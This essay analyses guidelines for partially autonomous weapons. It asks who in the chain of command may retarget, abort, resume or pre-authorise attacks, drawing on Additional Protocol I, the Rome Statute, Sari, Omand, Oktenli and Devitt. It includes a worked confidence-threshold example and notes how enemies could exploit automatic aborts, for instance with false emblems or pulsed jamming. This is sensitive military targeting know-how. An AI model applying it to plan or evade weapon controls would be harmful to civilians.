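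The committee used the principle mainly to argue against fully autonomous weapons, but it accepted partially autonomous ones only if the principle is respected, so the argument also applies to A, B and C.

But the principle gives the government a freedom, and a freedom doesn't usually restrict how its holder uses it. Suppose ministers approve a weapon that may attack any military equipment it finds, and a general launches it on their authority. The ministers have arguably used the armed forces exactly as they wished. The committee could answer that a government may not use this freedom to give it away. If weapon A can leave its framework and nobody can call it back, ministers no longer control what part of their armed forces is doing. This answer works well for weapons that nobody can confine or recall, but much less well for a weapon that stays within a very wide permission, since ministers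 could have made the permission narrower.

One might also object that presidents don't choose individual targets. An infantryman under fire decides whom to shoot at, and nobody thinks he has exceeded his authority by doing so. If the state can act through the judgement of a young private, it is not obvious why it can't act through software it has tested and approved.

The committee's definitions suggest a reply. It defined delegation of authority as a commander giving a clearly determined part of that authority to a lower commander, whereas its definition of a partially autonomous weapon mentions only the assignment of tasks. French law obliges the private to obey his superiors and makes him responsible for carrying out his missions. A weapon can have neither the duty nor the responsibility, so it can't hold any of the state's authority. This constitutional argument seems right, but while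 it rules out targets that nobody approved, it doesn't limit how much a commander can approve at once. A commander delegates no authority by assigning weapon A the task of finding radars, or by assigning it the broader task of finding radars or launchers.

The constitutional argument makes the clearest case for the chain of command rather than just any human. A technician and an allied officer are both people, but neither has authority from the French government unless it has given them some. The argument is also the most specific to one country, because it depends on how a particular constitution distributes military power. Other states would have to build their own version.

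### Responsibility for a target chosen after the last order

The committee's second guiding principle demands human responsibility in all circumstances. A defender of G5 can turn this into an argument about targets:

1. Some person must be able to answer for every attack.
2. Commanders can answer for an attack only if they could have foreseen and prevented it.
3. If a weapon chooses a target after its commander's last order, the commander could do neither.
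4. So a weapon may not choose a new target unless command approves it.

The usual legal basis for holding commanders to account is Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. The committee noted that French soldiers have no immunity from it. Under Article 28, a military commander is criminally responsible if:

- forces under the commander's effective command and control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction;
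- the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly;
- the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing the crime or were about to; and
- the commander did not do everything that was necessary, reasonable and possible to stop or punish the crime, or to report it to the authorities responsible for investigating and prosecuting it.

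Article 28 requires proof of greater knowledge for civilian superiors, such as ministers, than for military commanders. It applies to civilian superiors only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

Suppose weapon A is sent to attack a radar but switches to something its software classifies as a missile launcher. The object is actually a lorry carrying pipes, and the driver dies. Article 28 fits this case badly because it assumes that the commander's forces committed a crime. The court can try only human beings, and a munition has no intention or knowledge. If the soldiers who launched it did nothing criminal either, then on a literal reading there is no subordinate's crime for the commander to answer for. Prosecutors could instead charge the commander with committing a crime by launching the weapon. But most crimes under the statute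 require intent and knowledge, and a commander who expected the weapon to attack radars had neither in relation to the lorry.

The worry behind the argument is real, but the second premise is too strong, at least if foreseeing an attack means knowing the particular target. In *Command Responsibility* (2021), Miller, a US Army lawyer, pointed out that commanders have never directly controlled each pull of the trigger. Their responsibility comes from controlling the operation as a whole, through rules of engagement, limits on area and time, lists of protected sites, and rules about who may approve an attack that endangers many civilians. Miller would require designers to ensure that a commander can understand what the weapon can and cannot do, limit at least the time and space in which it operates, and investigate effectively when it does something unexpected. A commander who can do all this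 can reasonably answer for a strike on a radar that nobody had located at launch.

Miller also argued that commanders' duties to train their forces and to investigate and remedy possible violations allow for accountability even when a weapon does something nobody foresaw. They do, but mostly from the second incident onwards. A commander who learns that one weapon mistook a lorry for a launcher, and sends up another with the same software the next morning, should have known what might happen. But there may be nobody to convict for the attack on the first lorry. If a soldier had attacked it on his own initiative, a court could at least have tried him. This is the main way a weapon differs from a disobedient subordinate.

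The responsibility argument therefore supports limiting a weapon to choices its commander could foresee, but not requiring an order for every change of target. The second radar is well within that limit, since the commander sent the weapons to find radars. The launcher is outside it, unless the commander knew that A might attack launchers and had good grounds to accept this.

Article 28 also gives a reason to prefer the chain of command to an outsider. Commanders are liable because they have effective control and can take measures to prevent crimes. If the technician redirected weapon A without the commander's knowledge, the technician might well be guilty of a crime, but the commander, whose job is to prevent the next one, could plead that somebody else was in control.

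### A new target needs a new check

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, concerns "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that the protocol does not forbid attacking it. The rule also exists in customary law, which binds states that have not joined the treaty. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, examined how it applies when a weapon finds its own target. His analysis gives a defender of G5 the first three steps of an argument, but the defender has to supply the fourth:

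1. The duty to verify applies to the particular person or object that the weapon is going to hit.
2. Checking one object, or a category of objects, does not establish what a different object is.
3. So when the target changes, the new target needs a new check.
4. Only people in the chain of command can make that check.
5. So only the chain of command may change the target.

Sari defends the first three steps in detail. Someone can know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object on a sensor is a launcher or a lorry. He also cites the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general convicted over the siege of Sarajevo. The appeals judges refused to assess the lawfulness of attacks by the character of the zones where they took place, and looked at who was targeted in each incident. It is also not enough that a target once passed a check. The British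 military manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective after the formation using it has moved elsewhere.

Sari divides verification into four parts. A person or machine must gather information about the object, assess how reliable that information is, determine whether an object of this kind is a lawful target, and confirm that the object about to be hit is the one that passed the other checks. One of his examples closely resembles weapons A, B and C. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, flies to a set area, compares the radar signals it detects with a stored library, and dives on a match. According to its manufacturer, it breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting. The people who launch a Harpy make the legal determination in advance. They decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, and they decide how certain a match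 has to be. The weapon then carries out the other three parts, wholly or in part.

The proportionality rule adds a further check by forbidding attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Sari argues that nobody can complete this comparison until the actual target is known, because the harm depends on what is around the target. The following table applies his analysis to weapon A, starting once it has chosen its first radar. "Lapses" means that A can no longer rely on the earlier result.

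| Check | A switches to another radar | A switches to the missile launcher | A follows its radar out of the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the target | Lapses | Lapses | Holds for the radar, lapses for its surroundings |
| Reliability of the information | Lapses, but the commander's threshold still applies | Lapses, and nobody has set a threshold for launchers | Holds while A keeps track of the radar |
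| Legal status of this kind of target | Holds | Missing, because nobody settled it for this mission | Holds |
| Confirmation that this is the object checked | Lapses | Lapses | Holds while A keeps track of the radar |
| Civilian harm compared with military advantage | Lapses | Lapses, and nobody has considered the advantage | Lapses, because other people may be nearby |

When A switches between radars, it can repeat the recognition checks it made on the first one, and the commander's decision about radars still applies. That fits the looser reading of G5, which lets a weapon choose among targets of an approved kind. The difficulty with civilian harm remains, but it exists for the first radar too. Sari doubts that present AI can make the comparison. He suggests that designers could instead have the weapon disengage as soon as it detects possible harm to civilians, although this would make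 it much less useful.

People have not made the contribution they were supposed to make to the choice of the launcher as a target. This matters even if a missile launcher is obviously military, because a launcher is harder to recognise than a radar. A radar can be identified by its signal, which is also what makes it a target. A launcher may send out no signal, so weapon A would have to go by appearance. Sari discusses this problem in connection with the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided munition that uses learned visual features to identify targets. Such features only stand in for the legally relevant ones, and a lorry carrying pipes may share some of them. Rafael, the munition's manufacturer, treated whether it may attack a secondary target when it cannot find the assigned one as a matter for the user's policy and rules of engagement.

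Sari rejects the fourth step. In his view, Article 57 imposes obligations on people but doesn't require them to perform every part of the check themselves. For example, software that withholds fire whenever its confidence falls below a suitable threshold applies the rule that an attacker must presume an object is civilian when in doubt. He accepts that, other things being equal, people must take part if they can feasibly verify the target with more confidence than the machine. But if waiting for them would destroy the military advantage, he would allow a sufficiently capable machine to do all four parts.

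On this view, if weapon A detects the launcher while it is parked and the radio link works, A should normally ask before attacking. If the launcher is about to fire, the law might let A attack without asking, provided that A can tell launchers from lorries well enough. The duty to verify is therefore not a complete justification for G5.

The ICRC, by contrast, holds that people may not delegate the determination of lawfulness to a machine, so they have to make it when they activate the weapon, for every strike that could follow in the whole area and period. Sari objects that people cannot classify a specific target before anyone has found it. If the law reserved that task to them, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, and the ICRC does not believe this. The ICRC could answer that people can determine in advance that anything matching a narrow profile in a narrow area will be a lawful target,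 which leaves the machine only to find a match. Sari counts the matching as part of verification, so part of their disagreement is about where a technical task ends and a legal one begins. The ICRC's view gives the firmer answer on the launcher. Nobody assessed attacks on launchers at activation, so A may not attack it.

Neither view gives the chain of command a special role. When states negotiated Article 57, Switzerland and Austria thought its duties could realistically apply only to the higher levels of command. State practice has since gone the other way. Under the British manual, responsibility extends from commanders-in-chief to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative, and depends on whether the person had any discretion over how to carry out the attack. If the aim is only to check the launcher as well as possible, the best person might be the allied officer who can see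 it through binoculars.

### Information that a headquarters has

A target can be lawful, correctly identified and still the wrong one to hit. Friendly soldiers may be hiding next to the launcher, or another unit may be about to capture it. A ceasefire may have begun ten minutes ago. If the launcher can also fire nuclear missiles, the enemy might take the strike for an attack on its nuclear forces and respond accordingly. Weapon A's sensors would not detect any of this, but its commanders may know it or be able to find out. When a decision to change targets depends on such facts, the commanders should make it.

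NATO's targeting procedure, as Sari describes it, already follows this reasoning. The North Atlantic Council, made up of the member governments, defines which sets of targets the military may consider, and sensitive targets need approval at strategic or national level. Planners also rank targets by the commander's objectives and check whether an attack would be consistent with the alliance's public messaging. They keep a no-strike list and a separate restricted target list. Under NATO doctrine, targets on the restricted list are still valid military targets. A weapon that checked only whether the launcher was a lawful target could therefore attack something that its own side had good reason to leave alone.

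Staff could address part of this concern without giving command the final decision by loading the restricted list and the positions of friendly troops into weapon A before launch and sending updates during the flight. But without a link A will not learn of the ceasefire, and a link that carries updates can usually carry a request for approval as well. Relying on updates saves the time a person needs to consider the request. That time matters when the weapon has only seconds to act, but much less with a parked launcher and a munition with forty minutes of fuel.

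Headquarters can also be wrong or out of date. For targets that appear unexpectedly, NATO reduces its targeting procedure to a single decision by the commander who holds the authority to engage. In close combat, it leaves the whole decision to those who are fighting. The coordination argument therefore supports giving the decision to whoever has the relevant information, which may be a captain rather than a general. It still excludes the technician, who is unlikely to know about the ceasefire, and the allied officer, unless the two armies share their plans.

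### The case for leaving some choices to the weapon

*Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) argues against Human Rights Watch's call to ban autonomous weapons, and its legal case has been influential. Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught at the US Naval War College, argued that some conceivable autonomous weapons would be unlawful in themselves, while others would be unlawful only if someone used them in a way that broke the rules on attacks. They thought critics underestimated how far existing law would control such weapons. In their view, no weapon is entirely free of human involvement, because people program its parameters and decide to use it in a particular place.

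Schmitt and Thurnher's practical case for autonomous weapons was that an enemy can jam the link to a remotely operated aircraft, that future combat may be too fast for human operators, and that a single Predator drone needed at least 55 people by one estimate. They also warned that a ban could rule out weapons that might harm fewer civilians than existing ones. They called a ban premature because no fully autonomous weapon had got past the design stage, an argument that is now dated. Sari treats the Harpy as a weapon that selects its own targets, though the disagreement is partly about definitions, since Schmitt and Thurnher counted weapons that attack "categories of targets" chosen by a person as only semi-autonomous. By their definition, Weapon A would be semi-autonomous as long as it attacked radars.

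For Schmitt and Thurnher, whether an attack on the launcher was lawful would depend on the weapon and the place. A switch might be lawful in a desert where every vehicle is military, but unlawful beside a hospital. This is a strong argument against the claim that the law of war always requires a new order. But a state may hold its own forces to a stricter rule than international law does. The French committee was advising a minister on what France should do, so G5 can be sound policy even if Schmitt and Thurnher are right about the law.

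David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, also makes a moral case. A commission he chaired in 2014 on the security implications of drones concluded that, with the machine learning of the time, nobody could program autonomous weapons to follow the Geneva Conventions when fighting on land. The weapons could not, for example, distinguish civilians from combatants or judge proportionality. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*, adapted from a talk he gave in June 2026, Omand explains that recent advances in AI have changed his mind, and he now thinks it should be possible to train a system to act ethically.

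Omand starts with what a person has to judge before firing, including whether the target is legitimate, how good the intelligence is, how many civilians might die, whether a less harmful method would achieve the same result, and whether there is time to wait. He regards these as trade-offs between competing values, and thinks a trained system ought to be able to make them using weights that commanders have assigned. The system could record the weights for investigators to examine afterwards, which is rarely possible with a decision that a soldier made in three seconds under fire. If the machine gets it wrong, the commander who set the weights is accountable. Omand does not claim that machines are moral agents, and he wants them to decide only when a person has no time to, as when a swarm of drones attacks a warship.

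Omand offers no test results, and his wording is cautious ("should be possible", "ought to be able"). The warship is also one of the easier cases. He considers war at sea less ethically demanding than war in a crowded city, and weapon A has to search on land near a hospital. The French committee described a soldier who faces an armed person with an adult's build and childlike features. Even soldiers don't resolve that situation the same way each time, so it is unclear which answer a commander's weights should reproduce. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity*, an article from the year before Omand's talk, disputes the claim that autonomous weapons make war more humane. Its author and the military ethicist Neil Renic have argued that these weapons can instead erode moral restraint in the people who use them.

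The recorded weights would only partly settle who is responsible. They would show whether a commander had given the lives of lorry drivers almost no weight. But if the weights were sensible and the software mistook the lorry for a launcher, the commander might not be to blame for the recorded error.

Omand rejects the idea that a person must decide on each attack, but he wants the machine to remain under "meaningful human authority, although not individual human decision", with commanders setting weights much as they now set rules of engagement. This is a form of pre-authorisation. If command had assigned a value to launchers before the flight, weapon A could attack one when there was no time to ask, even though nobody had approved that particular attack. G7 would forbid that attack if the original framework covered only radars. If command had assigned launchers no value, A would have no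 commander's weight to apply, and Omand could no longer name the commander who set it as the person accountable.

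## How is an attack called off, and may a weapon do it by itself?

G5 also lets only the chain of command cancel a mission. With some weapons already in service, people can redirect or stop an attack after launch. The Block IV Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, entered the fleet in 2004 with a two-way satellite link, according to *Tomahawk* (2025), a fact sheet from NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation command. Controllers can use the link to send the missile to any of 15 pre-programmed alternate targets or to any GPS coordinates. The missile also carries a camera and can circle over an area while it waits.

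The 15 alternate targets resemble pre-authorisation because staff have chosen them in advance, although a person still orders the switch. New coordinates may point to a place that nobody considered before launch. Shephard Media's *Raytheon demonstrates Tomahawk re-targeting*, which relays an announcement by the manufacturer, describes a test in which a missile changed targets in flight on orders. The missile also sent a photograph to fleet headquarters and circled to await further instructions. DVIDS's *Navy Accepts Tactical Tomahawk to Fleet*, a US military news report, adds that the missile can circle until a more valuable target appears. All of these accounts concern redirection, which stops the attack on the first target but leaves a missile that still has to go somewhere.

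A guided bomb leaves the aircrew much less time, but they can sometimes still divert it. *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) recounts a case from NATO's 1999 air war against Yugoslavia. A pilot attacking a radar noticed a church nearby only after launching his weapon. He steered the weapon off the target, and it exploded harmlessly in woods.

Commanders can also call back an aircraft before it releases a weapon. In the same war General Wesley Clark, NATO's military commander, aborted a strike on the Serb broadcasting headquarters when American stealth aircraft were minutes away. According to AJR, a magazine about journalism, the aircraft had withdrawn their antennas to stay hidden from radar, and the Pentagon's spokesman compared contacting them to communicating with a submerged submarine. The order got through, but hiding an aircraft from the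 enemy can also make it harder to stop.

Loitering munitions leave more time for a recall. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) cites a flight time of up to nine hours for the Israeli Harpy NG. But a recall also needs equipment, which the French guidelines leave optional. The Harpy aborts an attack without an order when the target radar goes silent.

### Who has to stop an unlawful attack

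Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I makes stopping an attack a legal duty in some circumstances. An attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that:

- the target is not a military objective;
- the target has special protection, as a hospital does; or
- the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

Unlike the clause on verifying targets, this one doesn't specify who must follow it. Quéguiner, a legal adviser at the ICRC when he wrote the article, concluded that the clause applies at every level, and above all to the people carrying out the attack, because they may learn something the planners did not know. In his example, an aircrew ordered to destroy a command post sees a protective emblem, such as a red cross, on the building. The crew must suspend the attack, report the emblem and ask for confirmation.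 The attack stays suspended unless further information confirms that the building is a military target.

It is harder for one crew to judge whether civilian harm is excessive, because destroying one bridge may bring little advantage by itself but help stop an army if every other bridge over the river is destroyed too. Some lawyers have therefore argued that only those who gave the orders should be criminally responsible for a disproportionate attack of this kind. Quéguiner thinks this goes too far. In his view, a tank driver who sees fleeing civilians take refuge under a bridge he has been ordered to destroy must at least hold fire until they can leave, or ask whether the order still stands.

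Planners have the same duty. On 14 April 1999, NATO aircraft had already attacked a convoy in Kosovo several times when planners began to doubt that it was military. They suspended the operation for more than twenty minutes and sent a slower aircraft to check. Its crew reported civilian vehicles among the military ones, and NATO cancelled the remaining attacks. A source told The Independent that some information may have gone to an airborne command centre instead of directly to the pilots, and that the delay was one reason for the disaster. If so, this is a reason to let whoever first notices a problem stop the attack.

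The United Kingdom reads the duty more narrowly. Its declaration, reproduced in the ICRC's *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*, limits the duty to people with "the authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. This limit is reasonable for a soldier who has no means of stopping a missile, but a state could also use it to escape the duty by buying weapons that nobody can stop. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) largely closes this loophole by applying the rules on precautions to the choice of weapon. If another feasible weapon would allow a person to intervene and reduce the harm to civilians, those rules may require the attacker to use it.

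Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, holds that the person responsible must be ready to cancel an attack until it "is actually launched". He accepts that nobody can call back some attacks once they have begun, such as a shell fired from a field cannon. For weapon A, "launched" could mean the moment it leaves the ground or the moment it begins its dive, perhaps forty minutes later. The later moment is the better reading, because the weapon can hardly have begun to attack a particular radar before finding it. The pilot who spared the church could still act after releasing his weapon.

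### When the weapon detects the problem first

Suppose weapon A's camera detects people beside the radar it is targeting while nobody at headquarters is watching its images. Article 57(2)(b) does not bind the weapon, and it is also debatable whether anything has "become apparent" when only software has detected it.

Jensen argues that all autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, whether the evidence for doing so comes from outside or from the weapon's own sensors, and that states should test this ability before they field the weapon. He doesn't think the law requires a human to make the judgement. The ICRC holds that a self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself fulfil the attacker's duty, and that the user should be able to monitor the situation, intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. If a weapon does not allow this, the ICRC says it needs an effective mechanism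 for self-destruction or self-neutralisation, with self-deactivation as a backup. Jensen and the ICRC disagree about how much a person must do, but neither would have weapon A continue its dive merely because no commander has cancelled the attack.

The main argument for letting a weapon abort an attack by itself is that a mistaken abort is usually less serious and easier to correct than a mistaken choice of a new target. If weapon A misidentifies fence posts as people and holds its fire, the radar survives, but the commander can usually send weapon B. If A misidentifies a lorry as a missile launcher and attacks, it kills the driver, which no later order can undo.

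Most of the reasons for G5 also apply less to stopping than to retargeting. A weapon that holds its fire uses no unauthorised force, and there is no new target to verify. The argument that headquarters may have information the weapon lacks still applies, though. Weapon A may have no information that friendly aircraft will pass over in ten minutes and that the radar has to be out of action by then. If it held its fire, the aircrews would be at risk, and the commander might not have time to send another weapon.

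This is a good reason to report an automatic abort to command at once, but a weak reason to forbid it. The commander can write the conditions for an abort into the employment framework, for example that weapon A must break off if it detects people within a certain distance of the radar. Command has then decided in advance when to stop, and the weapon only carries out that decision. This would reconcile automatic aborts with G5. It also fits the American clause on weapons that cannot keep to their limits.

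Building the stop into the weapon has a precedent from 1907, when states agreed on rules for naval contact mines. Some of these rules required designs that became harmless when the user lost control of the mine. The ICRC regards such mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Nobody could then switch off a drifting mine by radio, so requiring a live order would have left it dangerous.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

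For weapons that defend people, wrongly holding fire can be the worse mistake. If a warship's gun holds fire on an incoming missile because the sensor data is doubtful, the crew may have no other chance to stop it. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini would by default have a person choose each target. For defensive weapons like the American Phalanx gun, the Israeli Iron Dome and the German MANTIS, however, they might accept a system that selects and attacks targets by itself while a person supervises and can abort. They concede that people may be unable to follow a defence that has to respond in a split second, and suggest helping the operator with a display that colours incoming objects by how closely they match known projectiles.

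Defensive weapons still need a way to abort an attack, because they can also hit the wrong target. Amoroso and Tamburrini mention that Patriot air-defence missiles have brought down friendly aircraft. A sensible rule for a ship's gun might require stronger evidence of a mistake before it holds fire against a fast object close to the ship than against a slow one far away. For loitering munitions, Amoroso and Tamburrini want tighter human control, since the conditions that justified activating the weapon may change quickly while it searches.

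Enemies can also exploit automatic aborts. If a weapon breaks off its attack whenever it detects a red cross, an enemy can paint one on a radar vehicle. The law of war forbids this misuse of the emblem, but an enemy may do it anyway. Human crews can be fooled too, but they may become suspicious after seeing several identical vehicles, whereas weapons with the same software might all react the same way every time. The ICRC says that users must understand how a system will react to deception before they activate it.

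An abort condition stricter than the law requires makes it easier to shield a target with civilians. If weapon A breaks off whenever it detects a civilian, one person standing beside the radar protects it, even where the law would allow the attack. A commander may still choose such a condition to spare civilians, but should expect the enemy to learn about it.

The signs that trigger an abort may also be genuine even if the enemy arranged them. DVIDS's *NATO, U.S. Claim Milosevic Uses Refugees as Human Shields* gives the American account of an attack on the Kosovar village of Korisa in May 1999, in which Serb officials said 79 refugees died. According to the Pentagon, Serb authorities had apparently moved the refugees close to a police command post, and NATO did not know they were there. If this account is right, a weapon that detected the refugees and broke off would have been responding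 to real civilians. Whether the law required breaking off the attack would have depended on how many deaths the attackers should then have expected and how important the command post was.

Automatic aborts can also fail to trigger when they should. The ICRC notes that a soldier putting down a weapon to surrender and one preparing to shoulder it may look similar to a sensor. A commander therefore can't assume that a weapon with an abort function will spare everyone it should.

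Aborting also doesn't remove the warhead. The pilot who spared the church could steer his weapon into nearby woods. Weapon A might be over a town with little fuel left, and even if it destroyed itself in the air, the debris would still fall. If its software chooses where to crash, it is choosing what to hit, so the argument that refusing to fire is the safer mistake no longer applies. The commander could approve crash sites before launch, and designers could build the weapon to disarm its warhead before it comes down. If neither is possible and there is enough fuel, circling until a person decides may be safer than aborting immediately.

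### Who may let the weapon resume

The argument for letting a weapon suspend an attack by itself does not support letting it resume by itself, because the risks are different. Once the weapon restores its own permission to fire, it could kill somebody by mistake.

If a person ordered the stop, the weapon should not lift it, because that would override the chain of command. An operator who stopped the attack on seeing civilians might be able to withdraw the stop order once the civilians had left, unless a superior had reserved that decision. Under G5, an officer who cancelled the whole mission would have to order a new one before the attack could resume.

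When weapon A itself has detected a red cross or people near the radar, the aircrew Quéguiner describes is a useful model. The crew suspends the attack, reports, and waits for confirmation, and it does not treat silence as approval. Letting A resume as soon as the people disappear from one camera image would be much less cautious, since they might only have moved behind a wall.

Automatic restoration is easier to defend when the weapon has only lost sight of its target, for example because of smoke. The commander's approval of radars still stands, and nothing suggests that the target has become unlawful. G7 does not apply, because resuming an approved kind of attack within the old employment framework does not create a new framework. Command should still set the conditions for resuming the attack before the weapon is launched. Otherwise, a designer's choice of software settings would determine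 when permission to attack is restored.

In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the independent researcher Burak Oktenli proposed a way to set such conditions. He defines a weapon's "permission state" as the set of actions its software may carry out without fresh human input, and stresses that legal authority remains with commanders and operators. A weapon may lose permission to attack when its navigation or its view of the target gets worse. Oktenli warns that if the software restores full permission as soon as one measurement crosses a threshold, even briefly, an enemy can influence when the weapon is allowed to fire by disturbing its sensors on and off.

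His principle is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately". The weapon should lose permission at once when a required condition fails, but should regain it only after good data has lasted for some time, an independent source has confirmed it, an operator has given new input, or some combination of these has occurred. The proposal has four parts:

1. Before the weapon enters service, its developers define what evidence it needs for each kind of action, such as navigating, tracking a target or attacking it, so that lawyers and commanders can review the conditions.
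2. They write separate rules for losing and regaining permission.
3. They tie each permission to the evidence that justified it. If weapon A starts tracking a different object, or if its software version changes, the old permission no longer applies.
4. Testers attack the recovery rules themselves, for example with pulsed interference, and plot the weapon's permissions over time to see whether any of them return too early.

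Oktenli wants the recovery rule to depend on the weapon. A short-range defence facing many missiles at once would need a different rule from a loitering munition near civilians. He also answers the objection that an enemy could create a safe area by jamming continuously. He says the weapon should lose only the permissions that depend on the failed evidence, so it might still navigate, watch the target or return to a designated area. This is reasonable but doesn't fully answer the objection, because a weapon that can only watch a radar doesn't disable it.

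The Pentagon already requires tests against adaptive adversaries and electronic attack. But Oktenli's Modern War Institute article includes no test results, so it remains to be shown how much his rules would reduce mistaken attacks and how many good opportunities would be lost.

### A score that hovers around a threshold

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose weapon A's software calculates a confidence score every second, between 0 and 1, that the object ahead is an air-defence radar. The commander has set 0.80 as the minimum for an attack. Smoke drifts in front of the object, and the score moves above and below 0.80 before it recovers.

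The table compares three rules. The first uses a score of 0.80 as the threshold for both withdrawing and restoring permission. The second withdraws permission below 0.80 but restores it only at 0.90 or more. The third works like the second but restores permission only after three consecutive scores of at least 0.90.

| Second | Score | Single threshold | Separate thresholds | Separate thresholds and three good scores |
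|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | May attack | May attack | May attack |
| 2 | 0.78 | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| 3 | 0.81 | May attack | Withheld | Withheld |
| 4 | 0.79 | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| 5 | 0.82 | May attack | Withheld | Withheld |
| 6 | 0.77 | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| 7 | 0.83 | May attack | Withheld | Withheld |
| 8 | 0.91 | May attack | May attack | Withheld |
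| 9 | 0.92 | May attack | May attack | Withheld |
| 10 | 0.93 | May attack | May attack | May attack |

With a single threshold, weapon A loses and regains its permission three times in ten seconds, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping". It could attack at second 3 because the score had risen by 0.03 since the second before, even if nothing about the object had changed. With separate thresholds, A loses permission once and regains it at second 8. Engineers call the use of separate thresholds hysteresis, and household thermostats use it to keep the heating from switching on and off every few seconds.

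With separate thresholds, a score of 0.85 is enough for an attack before a withdrawal but not after one, because the earlier drop in the score is evidence that something has disturbed the sensors. Raising a single threshold to 0.90 would not solve the problem, because the score could hover around 0.90 instead.

The more cautious rules also have drawbacks. If the object is a real radar that switches off at second 9, a weapon that waits for three good scores loses the target. If the score settles at 0.85, weapon A never regains permission by itself, and an operator has to decide whether it may attack. Separate thresholds do not protect against a decoy that scores a steady 0.95, so testers would still have to check how well the software recognises radars.

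## What may a weapon do when it cannot reach its commanders?

If weapon A's confidence score settles at 0.85, an operator has to decide whether it may attack, and needs a working link to do so. The link can fail if an enemy jams the weapon's frequencies, or if a hill or the curve of the earth blocks the signal to a low-flying munition. Over long distances, the signal may depend on a satellite or relay aircraft that isn't always available. Forces also switch off their own radios because transmissions can reveal their location.

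A commander who orders radio silence knows roughly how long it will last and can plan for it. Jamming comes without warning, and headquarters may be unable to tell a jammed munition from one that has crashed. The link may also fail in only one direction. If weapon A can receive but not transmit, the commander can still call it back but can't see the missile launcher it has found.

G7, the French guideline that command must explicitly validate any new employment framework, is still clear when the link is lost. If A cannot ask for permission to attack the launcher, it does not attack, even though the launcher may fire on friendly aircraft while A circles above it. Targets that command has already approved pose a more serious problem. G5 reserves the power to cancel a mission for the chain of command, but a commander without a link cannot use that power to stop attacks on those targets.

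### What the three weapons could do

Suppose jamming cuts off contact with all three weapons twenty minutes into their one-hour mission. Weapon A is tracking a radar, B is still searching, and C has found the missile launcher. Before launch, their commander could have chosen from at least five default responses to losing contact.

| Default | What the weapons do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Return | All three fly back to a recovery area | The radars survive, and soldiers have to recover armed munitions, if these can land at all |
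| Wait | They circle until the link returns or fuel runs low | The radars may move away, and enemy air defences have more time to shoot the weapons down |
| Abort | They end the mission and disarm or destroy themselves | The commander loses three weapons, the radars survive, and debris falls somewhere |
| Continue the last order | A attacks its radar, while B and C search for others | For up to forty minutes, nobody can stop them if civilians arrive or a ceasefire begins |
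| Act on pre-authorisation | As above, but C attacks the launcher if conditions set before launch are met | Nobody can stop them, and C may misjudge whether the conditions are met |

If weapons return or abort when they lose contact, an enemy can protect every radar with a jammer, which may cost much less than the radars. A commander with plenty of munitions might accept this near a town, but one whose aircraft will cross the area at noon might not. Weapons that wait for contact will eventually run out of fuel, so the commander must also decide in advance what they do then.

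The risk of continuing the last order grows with the time left in the mission. Suppose each minute brings a 1 per cent chance of some event that would make the commander call off the attacks. With forty minutes left, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33 per cent. With five minutes left, it is about 5 per cent. Real risks don't stay constant, but the calculation shows why a short mission can partly make up for a lost communications link.

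It also matters how specific the last order was. The Decoder's *Ukraine conflict* relays a report that a pilot had flown a drone close to a Russian tank when electronic defences cut the link, and that onboard software then took over and hit the tank. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes a Russian drone, the Tyuvik, whose developers say it can strike without contact with its operators once they have chosen the target. By both accounts, a person had chosen the target and the software only had to carry out the attack. Weapon B, by contrast, would have to find a radar that nobody on its own side has seen.

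The commander can also combine defaults. For example, A could finish its attack on the radar it is already tracking, while B and C wait five minutes and then return. The American directive would allow all three to keep attacking radars within their limits, so the commander or the designer has to make any more cautious choice.

### Advance control directives

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) contains the most detailed proposal for pre-authorisation. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, asks whether people can take responsibility for a machine's actions by deciding on them beforehand, when they have time to think. Some systems act too fast for anyone to follow, while others, such as a vessel that spends weeks crossing an ocean, do so little that nobody can keep paying attention.

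Her model is the advance care directive, a document in which patients record which medical treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. An advance control directive would do the same for an autonomous system that people cannot reach for a specified period. Devitt suggests that it contain:

- a general description of the system, including its range, sensors, communications and vulnerabilities;
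- assurances about the context, such as terrain and weather;
- the types of mission it authorises, and their parameters;
- the legal obligations and other rules that apply;
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk;
- who is responsible for functions that the manufacturer designed, and who for behaviour that the commander authorised;
- safety procedures;
- plans for handling and recovering a damaged system; and
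- the records that the system must keep for a later review.

For weapon C, the third item might allow it to attack a missile launcher inside the mapped area if the launcher is stationary and C detects nobody nearby. The second item would matter just as much, because if the staff assumed clear weather and C arrives in fog, the tests behind the directive no longer show how well C recognises launchers.

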